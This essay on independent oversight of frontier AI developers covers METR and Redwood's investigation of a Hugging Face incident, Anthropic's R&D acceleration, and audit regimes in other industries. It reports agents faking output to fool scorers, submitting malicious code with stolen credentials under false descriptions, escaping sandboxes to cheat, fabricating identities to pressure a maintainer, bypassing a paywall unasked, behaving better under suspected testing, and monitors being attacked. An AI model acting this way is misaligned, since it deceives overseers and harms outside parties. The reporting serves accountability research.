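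The test probably contributed to the agents' behavior. A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* said the investigators estimated that agents could not break 30 to 40% of the target programs in the intended way. Many agents may therefore have had no honest way to complete their tasks.

Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The US government's voluntary pre-release testing might therefore never have covered the prototype, even though it harmed an outside company.

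Agents had also deliberately faked output in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators saw were all crude trial runs, and the investigators found no case of an agent altering the underlying records. The agents usually seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. Still, an auditor who samples session logs normally assumes that the logged events happened, and a more capable group of agents might make that assumption unsafe.

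The investigators had too little time to read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. It sometimes described misconduct too favorably. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators noticed, and saw no sign that either had lied. Cross-checking with another developer's model would have been safer, but the review's readers could not tell whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

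OpenAI decided what the investigation covered. Virtually all the data came from July 7 to 13, although OpenAI itself has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded four other questions:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly
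- whether its planned fixes would be enough

OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI. The METR and Redwood team could not query the main model, which OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The team also did not see OpenAI's 37-page account before OpenAI published it, so the team's work does not confirm that account.

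OpenAI could also redact their report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One reader in the online discussion argued that nobody should call the report independent, and wanted outside teams to have the access and editorial freedom of American transport accident investigators. The objection seems right about the terms of the review, since Wijk and colleagues were free to judge the agents but had almost no opportunity to judge the company. There is still little reason to distrust what they found, because they produced 91 pages that were embarrassing to OpenAI, and the company helped them when their data fell short.

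### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's longest stay at a company was at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI is speeding up the development of new models. This matters for concentration of control because a company whose models accelerate its own research may be able to stay ahead of its rivals and keep deciding who gets the newest capabilities.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. That is more than 25 person-weeks, compared with less than four at OpenAI. The staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. The review comes fairly close to the second assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed, but only on a single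 question.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

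That estimate depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Access to unreleased models made a difference. Those models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could make that argument.

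METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

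Outsiders cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report states that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

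That is a plausible reason, and many people who worry about AI would not want such information to spread. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any valuable trade secret. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. METR acknowledges that readers still have to trust its judgement, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

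Anthropic also dropped one part of the work midway, a check on how it divides computing between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But outsiders have few other ways to find out how the company divides these resources. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

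### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. METR read the public and private versions of the August report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

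The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess. But most readers would have taken it to mean that the company was clearly short of a doubling, and nobody could have corrected them without seeing the private version. This is probably the best example so far of what outside reviewers gain from access to confidential documents.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. She did not present this as METR's official view.

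METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on the previous report, from February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the survey's small sample and framing, and notes that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests.

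### Other incidents, and the systems meant to catch them

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also broken rules. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed cases in which agents escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on their tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

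Two later cases at Anthropic were different. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test. In an internal statistics project, a Claude model got around a paywall to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic says the model did not access any individual voter's records. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed or confirmed both cases. Judging companies by a simple count of known incidents may therefore penalise those that look hardest for problems and publish the most.

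METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, to establish what drove the behaviour and how training or the conditions of use produced it. Ideally, it would have independent researchers do this, or at least review the company's work. The Hugging Face investigation partly addressed what drove the behaviour, since it recorded the reasons the agents gave. But the team could not run experiments on the main model, so it had little chance of tracing those reasons back to the model's training.

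Companies use monitoring systems to notice misbehaving agents, and outside reviewers have tested these systems at two companies. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. METR and Redwood later did a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found weaknesses in its monitoring as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The results suggest that a company's assurance that it monitors its agents is weak evidence that the monitoring works until someone has tried to get past it. They do not show that either company was unusually careless, because both exercises were meant to find weaknesses.

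### Aswad's question about Anthropic's terms

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment, workspace and internal tools, and kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

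In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

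A week later, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. It does so only in part by Bovens's definition of accountability. METR can question Anthropic and publish a judgement, and a bad judgement may damage the company's reputation. But METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything, and it depends on Anthropic's permission for continued access, which a rule against owning shares does not change.

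Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes other, harsher critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He also expects auditors with a badge and a desk to make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

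METR's work since then is some evidence that its evaluators were not captured. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, its staff published the finding that the company's August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic did not stop them, consistent with Dario Amodei's promise not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. But friendships may take longer than eleven weeks to affect evaluators' judgment, and evaluators who expect to return have more to lose than those who visit once.

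The terms also seem to be improving. When METR reviewed another section of the August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its review of their text. They worked from one internal document and called their review relatively lightweight. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had engaged them before the October announcement.

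Chiodo argues that documents alone are useless to an auditor, however many there are, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. METR's 15 interviews partly address the reliance on documents. Six people cannot provide expertise in every role at a company of Anthropic's size, so for now they have to choose a few subjects and leave the rest.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay from September, Cotra (2026) says she thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI, because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could check and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Better terms would not solve this problem. Expert judgement has to fill the gap, and she argues that a field cannot develop safety standards if that judgement is opaque. Her own employer's November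 assessment is a good example, because most of its best evidence was removed. Her objection is weaker for questions such as who can copy a model's weights, where an auditor can check a clear claim against records.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He suggests, crediting the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Members of Congress would not need Anthropic's invitation, but they might be more likely than METR to reveal the company's confidential information.

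METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information and treated both incidents as near misses. The incidents make it harder to dismiss companies' concerns about confidentiality as an excuse.

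### Tests that need no permission

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a public model without signing an agreement about redactions. Gray Swan, a security startup, runs a public tracker of how often different companies' AI agents cheat in its own test scenarios. It can compare companies on the same tasks, whereas each of METR's reviews covers only one company.

In August, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published a test in which it gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An embedded evaluator who logs in through Anthropic's internal tools may therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who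 leads Transluce, says that newer models no longer do so visibly and that the field does not know how to solve the problem.

Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it has no reason to suspect a test. Steinhardt doubts that reading random sessions is enough, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator could both sample sessions and run tests, and could run the same tests through an internal account and an ordinary one to see whether the answers differ. But outsiders cannot run any tests on a model like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack unless its owner agrees.

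### Admissions and undisclosed flaws

No published review appears to have examined how a company decides who gets a gated model, or how it handles the flaws that its models find in other people's software. Reviewers have come closest to the subjects of a control audit where those subjects overlap with the risk of AI agents misbehaving:

| Subject | Closest outside review | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
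| Admission decisions | None found | Everything |
| Usage logs | Tests of agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | Customers' use |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Hugging Face investigation; acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Who approved the use, and whether safeguards worked |
| Custody of weights | None found | Everything |
| Undisclosed flaws | None found | Everything |

The pattern is understandable because METR and Redwood specialise in the risk of AI systems escaping human control, and companies have invited them to study it. A team with that background may not think to ask why a hospital waited four months for access, and may not be well suited to judge the answer.

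Admissions would be an easy place to start. Six METR employees already have access to internal tools at Anthropic, and the application files contain little that would help a competitor build a better model. The reviewers would need a couple of security specialists, a written agreement covering the files, and permission to publish how often they disagreed with the company's decisions.

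## What do audits in other industries show about independence and enforcement?

METR sees only what an AI company agrees to show it and cannot make the company act on its findings. Other industries have arranged outside checks differently, some for long enough to provide evidence of what works. The arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can punish a company that does badly.

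| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can act against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, before reform | The factory | The factory | State regulator |
| The same audits in a trial | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | State regulator |
| US financial audits | A committee of the company's board | The company | Securities regulator, courts, investors |
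| Britain's Huawei centre | Nobody; one centre did all the work | Huawei | Government and phone companies |
| Website certificates | The certificate firm | The certificate firm | Browser makers |
| EU supervision of banks' technology suppliers | The law names the supervisor | The supplier, through fees | Supervisors and bank regulators |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nobody, under the arrangement itself |

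### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that these reports were unreliable. Plants could often buy a report for less than it would have cost to take the measurements. This happened even though the rules were strict on paper: an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

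Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, and they picked about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, when plants outside the new system were paying about 24,000.
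- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose figures best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They put 37% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, but repeat measurements found only 10% there. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from the auditors' character.

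Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what plants did only where the plants had reason to expect punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit.

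Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Repeat measurements alone, for instance, would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants would still choose their auditors. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat measurements might have started colluding with the auditors.

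Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012 but introduced them only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign projects at random. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment complains that audit findings are rarely public, so valuable information goes unused.

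Paying auditors from a central fund would change little at METR, which takes no payment for its assessments. But AI companies still choose whom to invite, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Assigning auditors by lottery requires a decent pool of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the trial's first year, but the AI industry has only a handful of evaluators for a handful of companies, so a lottery would not achieve much.

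The repeat checks are more promising. An engineer who returns to a chimney after ten days can expect similar smoke, whereas a model may have new filters by then. But old admission files and session logs do not change, so a second reviewer could redo a random fifth of the first reviewer's cases. If the first reviewer had approved ten files without reading them, the second would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of drawing at least one of them.

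### American auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that did not appear in its accounts. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Before the Act, they explain, American auditors answered only to state licensing bodies and a lightly enforced system of self-regulation. A part-time board oversaw them, but audit firms dominated it. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. Only two of its five directors are auditors. The PCAOB collects fees from listed companies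 and audit firms, so it doesn't depend on Congress for an annual budget. By the time of the review, it had more than 600 staff and about $180 million a year.

The Act also changed the relationship between auditors and their clients. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, which managers often did before. The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years, and audit firms may no longer sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Non-audit services fell from almost 51% of what audit clients paid their auditors in 2002 to about 21% by 2005.

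Congress did not go as far as the Gujarat trial, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but the idea was too unpopular to pass. When the PCAOB proposed the idea again a decade later, it received 630 public comments, and the House of Representatives voted to forbid mandatory rotation.

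The most disputed part of the Act concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent theft and fraud. The Act made most listed companies pay an auditor to examine these controls and disclose any serious weakness. It relied on pressure from investors and lawsuits, rather than a direct order, to get companies to improve them. This was expensive, especially for small companies, and regulators relaxed the rules in 2007. In a later survey, most respondents said the changes had saved them money, often 25% or more a year.

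Financial reporting seems to have improved after the Act, but Coates and Srinivasan say there is only weak evidence that the Act was the cause, and they found the research on its net benefit inconclusive. This is probably partly because stock exchanges changed their own rules at about the same time, and there was no unaffected group of similar companies to compare with. Coates and Srinivasan ask lawmakers to design future rules so that researchers can measure the effects. There are too few AI companies for a randomised trial across them, but a government could randomise within a company, for example by having outsiders review a randomly chosen half of refused applications and comparing what happens to the two halves.

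The clearest gain may be that somebody now checks the auditors. PCAOB staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 39% in 2024 and that quality improved again in 2025. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the typical audit is better than this. Even so, these rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and more than twenty years of inspections. The inspections may soon change, since the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul them (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

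No comparable body inspects the work of AI evaluators. When METR and Redwood used an AI reader that described misconduct too favourably, they caught the problem and disclosed it themselves. A less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet about it without anyone finding out.

AI audits also have no equivalent of the accounting rules. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audit regimes in nine industries, from aviation to nuclear cybersecurity. They concluded that auditors chosen by the company are good enough only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Advanced AI meets neither condition. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the deepest tests of models, and that audits of governance and security be left largely to private firms under public oversight. They argue that other industries already know how to do these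 audits and that most of them involve less sensitive information.

An audit of who controls cyber-capable models doesn't fit that division well. It is a governance audit in form, but its evidence includes unfixed flaws in other people's software and the names of people who hold keys to the weights. Under Stein and colleagues' test, such sensitive material calls for a public auditor or one appointed by a public body. Their case studies describe how industries assign audits, not how well the audits work, so this conclusion is only a reasonable starting point.

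Disclosure, which the Act relies on, would also be less effective for AI. Investors punish poor controls against fraud because fraud costs them money. They lose little when a water utility waits four months for a model, so disclosing the delay to them may change nothing.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the security of equipment it sold to British phone companies. Huawei owned and paid for the centre under an agreement with the British government. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre every year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

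According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. They needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, which typically took six months to get. They could read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers write. The NCSC approved their work plan, and in 2020 they produced 30 reports on products and networks.

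Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work free of influence from Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 it concluded that the safeguards had worked, with four lapses. For instance, Huawei had delivered six of nine pieces of requested hardware late and had let the formal authority of the centre's director expire in December before renewing it. Ernst & Young did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work or whether its approach was a sensible way to test the equipment, so a good audit result did not show that the equipment was safe.

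The HCSEC Oversight Board's view of Huawei's equipment got worse as the evaluation centre learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, it could give "only limited assurance" of this for 2017–18.

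There were two main reasons. First, Huawei's process for turning source code into working software was so inconsistent that the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Reading the source code carefully therefore gave much less assurance than it seemed to. Second, Huawei relied on an old operating system whose vendor was about to stop supporting it.

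The board did not accuse Huawei of sabotage, and Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 that it had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. In 2020 Ernst & Young again had no major concern about independence, while the board again gave only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The board could keep raising concerns about the equipment without having to prove anything about Huawei's motives, as a structural assessment should allow.

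Ten years of unusually deep access got individual faults fixed but did not change how Huawei wrote its software. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. By the start of 2021, it and the phone companies had fixed or replaced all but a quarter of the circuit boards that ran the old operating system. But the HCSEC Oversight Board found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering during 2020. The board could only advise. In July 2020, the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, after new American sanctions made the NCSC doubt that it could still vouch for some future products.

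Huawei paid for some very unflattering reports on itself, which counts against the idea that auditors always please whoever pays them. Unlike a factory in Gujarat, Huawei could not switch to a more lenient inspector, and it did not decide what the board published. The power to replace the auditor probably matters more than who pays.

An AI auditor also has to confirm that the system it inspects is the one in use. A cryptographic hash can prove that the weights on a company's servers are the ones the auditor tested, but the weights are only part of the service. OpenAI applies tighter limits to some accounts than to others, so an auditor would also need a record of the filters and settings for each group of users. It would have to check that record against live servers without warning.

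In other ways the auditor's job would be harder than the centre's. Specialists can work out what a program will do by reading its source code, but nobody can do this reliably with the weights of a large model. Developers also replace their models so often that a newly hired inspector who had to wait six months for clearance might start work on one that was about to be replaced. A team like Banbury's would therefore have to be set up before anybody needed it.

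### DigiNotar and the browser makers

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. Certificate authorities provide this by checking who controls a site and signing a digital certificate for it. Each browser maker keeps a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. An authority must pass regular audits to stay on the list, and it hires the auditor itself. In 2011 almost any authority on the list could sign a certificate for almost any website, so a break-in at the weakest one put visitors to almost any site at risk.

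DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. It had passed its audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers when, in the summer of 2011, an intruder broke in and created at least 531 false certificates. One of them could be used to impersonate any Google site, and somebody used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not warn the public or the browser makers. The breach became public at the end of August because an Iranian Gmail user asked in a public forum about a warning from Chrome, which had an extra check for Google's own sites.

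Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the servers it examined had no antivirus software and that one administrator's password gave access to all the machines that issued certificates. PricewaterhouseCoopers had either not looked at these weaknesses or not thought them serious enough to fail the company.

Google, Mozilla and Microsoft stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week, much faster than any regulator could have acted, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September. The browser makers only had to decide that they no longer believed the company's signatures, without proving bad faith or going to court.

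This was hard on DigiNotar's customers, who had done nothing wrong. Dutch public services relied on its certificates, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for several days at the government's request. Browser makers have since found less disruptive methods. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, an authority with a record of compliance failures, but would keep accepting those issued before a cutoff date, which gave customers time to find another supplier.

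Browser makers can punish auditors as well as certificate authorities. In 2016 Mozilla concluded that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete security method. Mozilla stopped trusting new WoSign certificates and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

The most useful reform after DigiNotar relied less on auditors. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that aren't in public logs, so an authority gains nothing by leaving one out. Nobody can edit these logs without being detected, and website owners can search them for false certificates in their own names.

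Amazon, Google and Microsoft come closest to having the power over an AI developer that browser makers have over certificate authorities. They sell Anthropic's models through their clouds and could refuse to carry a model without a decent audit. But all three have conflicts of interest, because they earn money from the models they sell, and Google also makes competing ones. Browser makers are not neutral either, since Google runs its own certificate authority, but they lose little by dropping a small authority.

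Such a boycott also would not stop a company from using a model internally. If it did stop sales, defenders would lose access along with everyone else, as they did in June when Anthropic cut off all users of Mythos 5. The Entrust method might work better, with cloud providers refusing a developer's next model while letting hospitals and power companies keep the current one.

Public logs could also be adapted. A stricter version of Anthropic's published hashes would require a dated entry for every serious flaw a model finds in someone else's software, and would impose a penalty if an auditor later found an entry missing. Nobody has the power that browser makers have to make such a log compulsory, so requiring one would probably take a law or a large group of customers.

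### Inspecting the suppliers of European banks

The EU has gone furthest in giving outsiders a right to inspect without an invitation. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the European financial authorities supervise the technology suppliers they designate as critical.

One authority leads the supervision of each of these suppliers. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. It normally gives notice, but can skip this if a warning would defeat the purpose. The suppliers pay for their supervision through fees based on turnover, but they cannot choose another supervisor, which removes the main conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial exposed.

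A supplier that refuses to hand over information, admit inspectors or report how it has acted on their recommendations can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of its annual turnover. A company with annual sales of €100 billion would therefore pay at most about €500 million, which is perhaps less than the secret is worth to it.

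The authorities also cannot fine a supplier merely for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, and the authority can publicize a refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. As with the browser makers, the real threat to the supplier is losing customers, and that threat is credible only if the customers can switch to another supplier. A regulator would hesitate to order banks to stop using a cloud service that they could not leave within a year.

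Most large suppliers are American, and DORA lets the lead authority inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object. An American supplier must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation if banks are to keep using it, but the people and records inspectors need may still be in the United States. Under the same terms, inspecting OpenAI's or Anthropic's American offices would also require the company's consent.

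There is little experience to judge by. The first designations are about a year old, and no fine or detailed inspection report seems to have become public. Britain's scheme is even newer. Its regulators can set rules for designated suppliers, order them to take specific steps and, if necessary, restrict the services they provide to financial firms.

U.S. bank regulators have had the power to examine banks' technology suppliers since the 1960s. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia, they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away. Even when inspectors have a legal right of access, a company still has a lot of influence over what they learn, because it knows its own systems far better than they do.

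Even if the EU designated an AI developer under DORA, the law would cover only part of what matters about cyber-capable models, because its purpose is to keep financial services running. Supervisors could ask whether the developer protects banks' data and could survive an outage, but not why a hospital failed to get access or what staff do with an unreleased model. The procedure is also slow, which suits data centres better than models. A developer would have 60 days to answer a recommendation about a model's safeguards, and it might replace the model in that time. Supervisors would do better to make recommendations about things that outlast any one model, such as who may approve internal use and how quickly the company reports flaws.

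Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US could need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains as risky and concentrated as it now appears. This is a rough extrapolation from other industries and could easily be several times too high or too low. But Banbury needed about 40 people for one supplier's equipment in one country, so a team of six would be far too small. Many of the staff would have to be specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself, more than 70% of the people on audit teams are technical experts. AI companies are already competing for most of the people who could do this work.

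## What do current laws and public commitments require?

AI evaluators in the United States mostly have to rely on promises, whereas Banbury's inspectors and Europe's bank supervisors could cite a written agreement or a statute when they asked a company for something. The widest promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commits six companies to hire an outside auditor but sets no penalty if they don't. Laws in California and the EU do carry penalties, but they rely heavily on companies' self-reporting. Neither the Accord nor these laws cover how a developer decides which hospitals or governments get a cyber-capable model.

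### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on September 29, 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" and that day ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both train their own models and sell other developers' models.

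webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
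3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems get fixed.

The first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so an auditor could examine models that a company never plans to sell, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

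The third layer is weaker than it appears, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer's policy is to review one in every ten thousand suspicious sessions. If it follows that policy, the control is operating as intended, even though it would miss nearly every attack. A good auditor would object, but the Accord does not require an opinion on whether the controls are adequate.

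The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm assessing controls it helped to design, which American law largely forbids in financial auditing. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the Accord's text confirms that these definitions are missing.

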